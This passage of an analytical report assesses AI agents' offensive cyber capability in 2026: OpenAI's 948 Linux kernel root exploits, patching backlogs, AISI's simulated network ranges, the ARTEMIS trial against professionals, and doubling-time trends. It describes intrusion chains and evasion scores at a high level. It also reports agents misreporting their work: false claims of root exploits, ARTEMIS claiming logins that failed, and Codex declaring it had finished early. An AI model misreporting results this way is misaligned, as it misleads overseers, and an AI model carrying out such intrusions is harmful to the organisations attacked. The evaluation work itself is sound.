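OpenAI ran the largest of these searches in mid-October 2026, on the latest Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one run produced and validated exploits for 948 flaws, with a patch for each, at a cost of $1.2 million. The exploits are all local privilege escalations, which give full control of a machine (root access) to somebody who can already run programs on it as an ordinary user. An attacker without that access would first need another way into the machine.

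Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the fullest account of the stages. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, which made up about 7% of the code, or some 2.8 million lines. A second group read that code and flagged 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each flaw in a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours. Finally, agents tried to write exploits for the most promising flaws on machines with an ordinary Linux distribution's standard protections switched on.

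| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage | Whole cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Exploited to gain root | 948 | 55.0% | $1,280 |
| Exploited and previously unknown | 588 | 62.0% | $2,064 |

The last column divides the total cost, $1,213,430, by the number of flaws at each stage. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* gives 1,726 reproduced flaws instead of 1,724, but only 1,724 matches the reported rate of 74.7%. The figure of 588, from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, is the most relevant to reach because someone had evidently already found the other 360 flaws.

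The 55% probably understates the agents' skill. They wrote 1,169 working root exploits, and OpenAI merged those that exploited the same flaw, which left 948. If the 1,724 reproduced findings also contain duplicates, a fairer figure could be as high as 1,169 out of 1,724, or 68%. The agents also tried to exploit only the promising findings, and they produced 291 demonstrations of flaws that leak information without giving root access.

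A reproduction rate of 75% is remarkable compared with the false-alarm rates of the head-to-head trials. OpenAI's agents still claimed some successes wrongly. In an early run, they reported 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had gained root through a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check. Such a mix-up could lead a defender to patch the wrong flaw and believe the problem solved, but it would make no difference to an attacker.

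Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for exploits of this kind. OpenAI's average cost of $1,280 is about a sixteenth of the lower prize. The prizes are high because such exploits are rare, so multiplying them by 948 to get a total of $19 million to $66 million means little. The $1.2 million covers only the use of the model, not the work of the researchers who built the system or of those who checked every exploit and patch by hand.

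No conventional tool both finds crashes and turns them into exploits, so there is no equivalent cost to compare. A fuzzer would find crashes for much less money, but it wouldn't write the exploits. Until recently, human specialists did almost all of that work.

OpenAI's results have also grown quickly. In August, when it launched the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, it reported more than 400 flaws in a popular kernel that could lead to privilege escalation, according to The Hacker News (2026). Those were flaws, not finished exploits, so this count and the newer one measure different things.

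### The exploit that needed an expert

Only months earlier, the Arizona State group's agent had found and explained the race condition in the networking code but couldn't turn it into an attack. The flaw immediately set off the kernel's check for memory released twice, which killed the process before the exploit could use the memory. The agent spent two days trying to get round the check and failed every time.

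A human expert then used an unrelated part of the networking code to delay the second release. This allowed the agent to finish the exploit, though it needed more help. It kept trying published techniques that could not work because they used a different region of memory, and it learned this only from the errors. A trained expert would have ruled them out in advance. Bajaj and colleagues concluded that complex flaws in a hardened Linux kernel still require human expertise at critical steps.

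They were using Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos Preview wrote root exploits for Linux on its own, including some that relied on subtle race conditions and got past the kernel's randomised memory layout. The older model had failed at a similar task. OpenAI's run then produced hundreds of such exploits. In a sample of 166, its researchers counted ten techniques that were new both to them and to outside kernel specialists. In the Arizona State case, it was the human expert who found an unfamiliar way round a protection.

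Less than a year later, the conclusion of early 2026 therefore no longer holds as a general statement about agents. But the two tasks differed in that OpenAI's agents could drop a flaw that was hard to exploit and try another, while the Arizona State agent had to exploit the one it was given.

*ExploitGym* comes closer to the harder task. The benchmark's 898 real flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. In the original tests, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 flaws (17.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 120 (13.4%). OpenAI now reports 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a relative gain of about half in about three months. OpenAI may have used a different setup, so its two figures are safer to compare with each other than with the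 original results.

The strongest model, at 48.5%, still fails on more than half the flaws it is given. Human experts may also fail on some of these, and others may be like the networking race, where one idea from a specialist would make the rest possible. People therefore still have a role when a particular flaw matters. But an attacker who wants root access rarely needs a particular flaw and could use any of the 948.

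Nearly all the evidence about GPT-6 Cyber comes from OpenAI, which has withheld the technical details for safety reasons. There is some outside evidence about GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how Astra found a previously unknown memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran code with the server's privileges. The flaw affected several release lines, including the latest.

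### Do the fixes keep pace?

The flaws found in all of these searches were reported to people who could fix them, and only selected users had access to the strongest models. One interpretation is that more capable agents mainly make software safer. Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

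Firefox is the best case for this argument. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and the fixes reached users within weeks. The fixes also seem to have removed flaws that attackers would have used. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for breaking into fully updated software, Mozilla fixed a flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams that had registered to attack Firefox then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that several teams had been relying on the same flaw or a similar one. The 360 kernel flaws that others already knew about also suggest that independent searchers find the same flaws. When they do, each fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker could have used.

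The kernel's record is more mixed. When OpenAI's scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, kernel developers had patched 61 of the 948 exploited flaws and were preparing patches for 43 more. Another 299 were being publicly reported and discussed. The remaining 545, or 57%, had no public step towards a fix. If developers kept patching or preparing patches for 104 flaws every ten days, they would need about three months to cover all 948. The actual time could be shorter or longer, because the pace depended partly on OpenAI's own reviewers and because the company began with the most serious flaws, as the kernel community had suggested.

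The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, gives a more favourable account, saying that the owners had patched every reported flaw. The stage-by-stage numbers make that very doubtful for the kernel. In a report on the kernel's weekly progress on 8 November, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, and added that this "sounds lovely if true". His remark is too guarded to settle the matter.

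Curl's maintainers are struggling to keep up with security reports. In May they were receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. For each report, somebody has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Stenberg says false reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The reports are now mostly accurate, so the team can't ignore them. Many concern combinations of options that no real user would choose, but the maintainers still have to work out whether each one is a vulnerability.

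People still do much of the work of fixing the flaws that agents find. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November batch, eleven were still open when Stenberg wrote about it. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a very long report and write the fix. OpenAI's kernel run produced a patch for every exploited flaw, though researchers reviewed each patch before sending it.

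Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public as soon as they are reported, so that more people might help. Stenberg describes the change as a way for overloaded maintainers to survive. It also gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix reaches users, a risk he accepts only for these less serious flaws.

Users can remain exposed even after a flaw is fixed. Curl's team confirmed September's high-severity flaw within hours of the report, then shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out sooner. But curl runs in an estimated thirty billion installations, and the makers of phones, cars, televisions and servers still have to adopt the new version. Until they do, anyone can see from the published fix where the flaw was. Stenberg has noticed that researchers immediately feed each new batch of fixes to their models to look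 for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair. Criminals can do the same. OpenAI expects that, within a few years, less capable models may be able to write exploits for publicly disclosed flaws. According to Google figures reported by ITPro, monthly disclosures have more than doubled since January 2026, and the number of exploited flaws has risen similarly.

Whether defenders have the advantage therefore seems to depend a good deal on how many people a project can call on. Mozilla had over a hundred, while curl has a small group of maintainers who are close to exhaustion. It also depends on who has the better model. GPT-6 Cyber's 81 finds in Firefox show that a new generation of models can find flaws the previous one missed, so defenders have to repeat the search with each generation and finish before attackers get a comparable model. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, some security researchers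 told TechCrunch that OpenAI's limits on access already leave defenders behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

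## Simulated company networks: three AISI ranges

Exploiting a flaw in a browser or a kernel is one step of an intrusion. To take over a company's network, an intruder usually has to find the machines on it, get into one, collect passwords, move to another machine, and repeat this until they have an account that controls the whole network. Conventional tools help with each step, but a human operator has to connect the steps. Some worms, such as NotPetya in 2017, have spread through company networks without an operator, but a worm repeats the same few techniques on every machine.

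Cyber ranges test whether an agent can do the operator's job. The UK's AISI has experts build simulated networks in which exploiting each weakness lets the attacker reach the next. Its first two ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out the phishing email or stolen password that starts many real intrusions.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, from the first look around a company network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

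| Model | Reported | Average steps completed | Full solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |

The average of 22 steps says something about where Mythos Preview failed. Its three full runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the seven failed runs got through about 18 steps each. Suppose instead that every step were equally hard, with the same chance *q* of success. Then

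$$q^{32}=0.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.963$$

and the failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The real failures came later, which suggests that a few hard steps in the second half of the chain did most of the damage.

By the same formula, raising *q* from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the rate of full solves from 30% to 60%. The newer checkpoint's six solves may therefore reflect a fairly small improvement at each step, or luck. With ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for the success rate are about 11% to 60% for the older checkpoint and 31% to 83% for the newer one.

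Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, forty times what AISI allows on many of its puzzles. Models got further as they used more tokens, and AISI expects they would have made more progress with a higher limit.

The network was an easy target, though, because it had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

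### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range simulates an organisation with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

By May the newer checkpoint had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first full solves by any model. AISI took this as a sign that a model can become noticeably more capable between releases, without a change of name. The test used one simulated plant that nobody was monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model could sabotage a real plant, where operators can intervene and equipment often has separate safety systems.

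These solves also meant that the best models could finish every range AISI had. AISI had already written in April that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between strong models, and it was working on harder ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review its design.

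Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and endpoint protection software watches individual machines for malicious activity. The models had no login for the network and started on a Kali Linux machine that could reach it. They had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker on a Windows network can often use in place of the password.

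In the earlier ranges, the builders included a route for the attacker to find. They included none in Zero Energy, and the NCSC's reviewers found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models were given the goal but no hints or internet access.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

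| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Despite the small number of runs, the lower end of the 95% interval for each model's success rate is about 75%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines reported this run's time as about five hours, including Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

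AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra had come out in September. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through them the first time we tested", and that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

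The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They guessed how a protected service behaved, ran experiments to check, and combined what they learned on different systems. When a tool didn't work, they repaired it or wrote another. They drew on cryptography and on the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols. The earlier ranges may have given models less reason to work this way, since their builders had planted a route. That may not fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same hardened network and failed. The behaviour resembles the "insight" that Zhang and colleagues had found missing from agents in 2024.

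Tests of single skills had shown a much smaller difference between the models. In September, Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% of attempts at isolated network-attack challenges, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of them. An agent with a 94% chance at each step would finish a ten-step attack about 54% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy therefore probably came from particular steps it could not do, rather than from occasional slips adding up.

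### How far the caveats go

The most serious problem with the test was a misconfigured router in the range, which let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI said that this put the models in a position of "assumed compromise", though they still had no login.

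Zero Energy is therefore poor evidence that the models can get into a hardened network from outside. It is much better evidence of what they can do once they reach the internal systems, which a real attacker can do through a phishing email or a stolen laptop. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening but made no progress with it. AISI plans to correct the fault and to test models from both outside and inside the network.

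The mistake also makes the NCSC's review less reassuring. AISI's own checks had missed the router problem, so a failure to find a complete route doesn't mean the network was nearly impregnable. Real company networks also have accidental holes like this, and probably more of them, because most don't get five months of design work.

AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that didn't work well in its virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in a machine's memory out of reach of the rest of the system. Attackers often steal such secrets to move from one machine to the next, so Credential Guard might have blocked some routes or slowed the attack. Without a rerun, it is hard to say how much difference it would have made. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. That matters less, since the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from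 10 to 13 November and many companies install updates a couple of months late.

The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that build up in a real organisation. A real network could be harder to attack, because a larger network takes longer to explore, or easier, because old servers and careless users give an attacker more to work with. AISI concedes that most organisations now rely on cloud services, which the result does not cover. In a separate project, AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a cloud system. Using less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The engineers could understand the path but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This is one case, but it suggests that the models' skill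 is not limited to Windows networks.

AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so the results are better evidence of what the models can do than of who could use them for such an attack. Ordinary customers get versions with safeguards and monitoring, so an attacker would have to get past both or find an equally capable model without them.

AISI regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

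Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but told organisations not to read it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network, or that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Given the standard of security that the NCSC commonly finds, he still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

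Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also advised them to take systems off the internet where they can, fix flaws in the remaining exposed systems within hours, and watch those systems continuously. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but most organisations do not yet follow it.

### Networks that fight back

None of the three ranges had anyone trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, but no security team read its warnings, cut off a machine or changed a password. This may be the largest difference between the ranges and a well-run company, where a security team could stop an attack by noticing just one of its steps in time.

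Suppose that defenders detect and expel an intruder after an average of *D* hours, with the same chance of doing so in every hour. An attack that takes *T* hours then finishes first with probability

$$P = e^{-T/D}$$

If *D* is 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median run would finish first about 17% of the time, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about 53%, and the fastest run about 80%. The value of *D* is an assumption, and real detection depends on what the attacker does as well as how long the attack takes. But the formula shows why speed matters to both attackers and defenders. The median time fell by nearly two-thirds between the two Astra models, which helps an attacker even if the success rate in an undefended network stays the same.

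There is little sign that the models are getting better at hiding. Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. The Zero Energy results don't contradict that score, since the range had no security team to evade. According to Diario TI, Haigh thought that attacks like those in the range would be detectable, but detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

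Some defenders may soon be models themselves. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) first tested language-model attackers on static networks of two to about thirty machines, drawn from three sources. The attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than the other models on every platform. The paper then added a defending agent, also running Opus 4.6, to two of the simulations.

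In a military-intelligence scenario, the defender kept the attacker from compromising any of the 15 machines in 48 minutes. In a simulated company, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. Tripling GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would cut its chance of beating the 24-hour defenders from 53% to about 15%. That calculation uses a result from a different model and network, so it illustrates the value of delay but doesn't predict what would happen in Zero Energy.

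The researchers also tested a defending model that an organisation could run on its own computers. It removed some malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place, but it did not defend the company network properly. They attribute the gap to a general prompt not adapted to either model or the scenario. The study covers only two defended networks, so it cannot show which side has the advantage in general, but it does show that a score on a static range can greatly overstate an attacker's chances against an active defender.

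### What a baseline without a model would be

AISI mainly compares models with other models. The estimate that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones allows a rough comparison with people, but it doesn't show how far conventional software would get by itself.

The obvious software to try is scripted attack emulators, which companies already use to test their defences. Caldera, a free one from the American non-profit MITRE, carries out known attack techniques and uses fixed rules to choose the next technique based on what it has found so far. It is closer to an agent than Metasploit is, because it can link several steps without a person directing it.

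How a script compares with an agent depends on what the script's author knows. Someone who knows the planted route through The Last Ones could write a script that completes all 32 steps every time at almost no cost, but like the solution scripts for Cybench, it would only replay its author's solution. A fair test would use a general library of techniques, assembled by people who had never seen the range, and count the steps it completed before getting stuck.

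Opus 4.6's average of 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones would look like a small gain over existing tools if a script completed 14, and a large one if it completed two. A script would probably fail on Zero Energy because the builders had tried to close the known routes, though the router mistake might have helped it too. A person with conventional tools would be a stronger comparison. One of the best-known tools is SpecterOps's BloodHound, which maps the permissions an intruder could use to move from one Windows account to another.

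AISI gives no score for a script on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower, and on Zero Energy it compares a script with GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers could compare scripts with AI systems on *AgentCyberRange*, whose eight simulated company networks contain 156 internal machines and are open to anyone. The Fudan University team that built it gave six AI systems the same prompts and budgets and used software to check the results. Researchers could test a conventional tool the same way.

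### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

A trial on a real network comes closer to comparing an agent with a person using ordinary tools. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had agents and ten paid professionals look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each participant received a student-level account and a machine running Kali Linux. Several of the researchers, most of them at Stanford University, had also worked on Cybench.

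The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS for the trial. A supervising model keeps a task list and sends out sub-agents with task-specific instructions. A separate module checks whether reported flaws are relevant and reproducible. ARTEMIS can work for hours because it saves a summary before clearing its memory. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked the professionals to commit.

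They scored each flaw *i* by adding its technical complexity to a weight for its severity:

$$S=\sum_i (TC_i+W_i)$$

The weight *W* runs from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one. Complexity *TC* is the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the participant confirmed the flaw but didn't exploit it, the scorers instead subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty from the detection difficulty. A flaw rated 5 on both would earn 10 complexity points if exploited and 4 if only confirmed.

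| Participant | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixture of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| Cybench agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| Cybench agent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

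The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking doesn't depend much on the unusual formula, because this version also came second on severity alone and third on both complexity and the number of valid findings. The formula favoured the agents because it didn't deduct points for false reports, but the winning professional had a head start from doing a good deal of outside reconnaissance before receiving the machine.

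The professionals relied heavily on conventional tools. They mapped the network with port scanners, ran a vulnerability scanner and used sqlmap against databases. The best of them checked the output by hand, while weaker ones trusted it too much and missed things. The trial therefore tested ARTEMIS against people using conventional tools, a comparison missing from the earlier GPT-4 trial against ZAP and Metasploit.

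The university's security routine gives an indirect idea of what scanning achieves by itself. The university scanned its systems every month with Qualys, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and set deadlines for repairs. Every professional still found at least one critical flaw, and together they found 49 different valid flaws. Qualys may have missed these flaws, or the staff may not yet have fixed them.

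The other agents mostly reported the kind of flaw a scanner finds. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that it had finished after less than 20 minutes. Incalmo, an agent designed for attacks across several machines, got stuck in early reconnaissance because its plan was too rigid, and found nothing. Incalmo uses a language model, so it isn't a scripted baseline, but it shows how a fixed plan can fail on an unfamiliar network.

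The design of the agent made little difference on puzzles but a large one on the university network. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and the Cybench agent 45.9%, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, also with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and the Cybench agent 19.4. Keeping track of many leads for ten hours matters much more on a real network than on a puzzle with a single target. The best version of ARTEMIS combined several existing models from 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the hands-on work.

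ARTEMIS had two clear advantages over people. It could follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It also worked easily from the command line, which let both versions of ARTEMIS get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because modern browsers would not open its web page.

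Elsewhere, working from the command line held ARTEMIS back. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS had trouble using the page, reported some minor faults in its settings and moved on. It also claimed to have logged in to systems when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. When the researchers gave it hints about the Windows flaw and three others it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was recognising what to pursue rather than carrying out the attack.

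The often-quoted cost of $18 an hour is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh among the 15 scored participants. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Over ten hours, the second-placed version cost roughly $66 per valid finding and the cheaper one $30. The professionals together submitted 69 valid findings, counting duplicates, so at $60 an hour each finding would have cost about $87. These figures exclude the time spent rejecting false reports and the time of the researcher who watched every agent session, ready to stop it.

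The trial was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks, and too small for firm statistical conclusions. As in the ranges, the defenders did not try to stop the attack. The IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that their systems would otherwise have blocked. ARTEMIS showed that, under these conditions, an agent could search a real network about as well as a good professional.

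## How fast the limits fall: AISI's measured trend

The Cybench group said in 2024 that agents might "soon" outclass conventional tools, but gave no date. Agents have since passed one limit after another, but we can't calculate a rate because the tests, which include forty puzzles, a set of web flaws and a simulated network, have no common scale. AISI has tried to create one for its own hacking tasks by measuring how long a task an agent can complete, based on the time a human would need for it.

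### From task lengths to a doubling time

AISI borrowed its method from METR, which developed it for software engineering. The method first requires a length for every task, meaning the time a human expert needs to complete it. AISI uses its "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

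Each model then attempts the tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, and the method describes this decline with a logistic curve. If *L* is the length of a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, the curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{H_{50}}{L}\right)^{k}$$

*H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The parameter *k* measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *H*₅₀ and *k* that best match the model's successes and failures.

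AISI usually reports the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and *k* is 1. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on an hour-long task, 2 to 1 on a half-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, the 80% horizon is *H*₅₀ divided by 4^(1/*k*).

The last step compares models released at different times. AISI takes the most capable models of each period and fits an exponential to their horizons:

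$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/D}$$

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the number of months since then, and *D* is the doubling time. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope 1/*D*:

$$\log_2 H(t)=\log_2 H_0+\frac{t}{D}$$

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, also fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's software horizons against release date.

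AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes and are similar to those in the suite. This 16-minute horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model takes or how long it can work unattended.

### Eight months, then 4.7

In November 2025, AISI first estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The task lengths used for this estimate were all expert estimates. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the horizon may have been doubling faster. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, listed the eight-month figure among its headline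 findings without that qualification.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it multiplies by 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 if it doubles every eight months.

AISI describes the change as an acceleration, though some of it may come from the different start dates of its two estimates. The first estimate covered models since early 2023. The second started in late 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A trend line fitted to the longer period averages slower early growth with faster recent growth. The later start better reflects the recent pace but leaves fewer models to fit. AISI tested the effect of having fewer models by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

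*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a study from outside AISI, applied METR's method to five hacking benchmarks with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long. It found that the horizon was doubling about every five months and that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. AISI's 50% horizon for about the same time was over an hour, at least ten times as long.

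Much of that gap may come from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Peters relied heavily on AI to make these estimates and took all of the longer tasks from capture-the-flag competitions. The main reference point was Cybench's first solve times, which are the times of the fastest team in a contest. If a puzzle would take a typical expert five hours but the fastest team solves it in one, a model that solves it is credited with a one-hour task. In a discussion of the work, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the horizons were so much lower than METR's for software.

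An error of this kind affects the horizon more than the doubling time. If every task takes five times as long as its recorded time, every horizon is five times too low, but the line through them has the same slope. The slope changes only if the error depends on task length, and it may here, because teams can split a long puzzle between their members. Suppose one puzzle has ten times the recorded time of another but would take a lone expert 20 times as long. The logarithm of 20 is 1.3 times the logarithm of 10, so the slope would be 1.3 times as steep, and a doubling time of 5 months would become 3.8 months.

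Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with a budget of two million tokens, could complete half of the tasks that take people about three hours. Peters's line would have given about 18 minutes for February 2026, when both models came out. It is unclear how much of this roughly tenfold gap reflects faster progress, because the two sets of human times are so different.

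| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | since early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times | AISI |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | AISI |
| Peters, mid-2025 | about five years | 5 months | 5.3 times | Peters |
| Lyptus, longer period | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times | The Decoder |
| Lyptus, recent period | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | The Decoder |
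| METR, software tasks | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times | AISI |

AISI calculated the last figure from METR's results at 80% success. An earlier METR estimate for software, which Peters set out to compare with hacking, was about seven months.

The estimates for the period since 2024 are fairly close, between 4.2 and 5.7 months. They are not fully independent, because they all rely on METR's method and on tests of many of the same companies' models. But AISI, Lyptus and METR used different tasks, so one odd set of tasks is unlikely to have produced the whole trend.

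### A forecast that failed

AISI wrote that its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Anyone planning defences will still be tempted to extend it, and enough time has passed to check how accurate that would have been.

Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If its horizon had grown along AISI's trend, the time needed to reach eight hours, or 480 minutes, would have been

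$$t=D\log_2\frac{480}{16}\approx 4.9\,D$$

That would take 39 months at a doubling time of eight months, or until around the end of 2028. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would take 23 months, or until late summer 2027.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more in AISI's suite on every attempt, within the token limit. For April 2026, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 29 minutes at the slower rate and 45 minutes at the faster one.

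An unlucky choice of tasks can't reconcile either figure with the results. With *k* equal to 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 45 minutes would complete an eight-hour task about 27% of the time. If the tasks were independent, it would complete all six about once in 2,400 tries.

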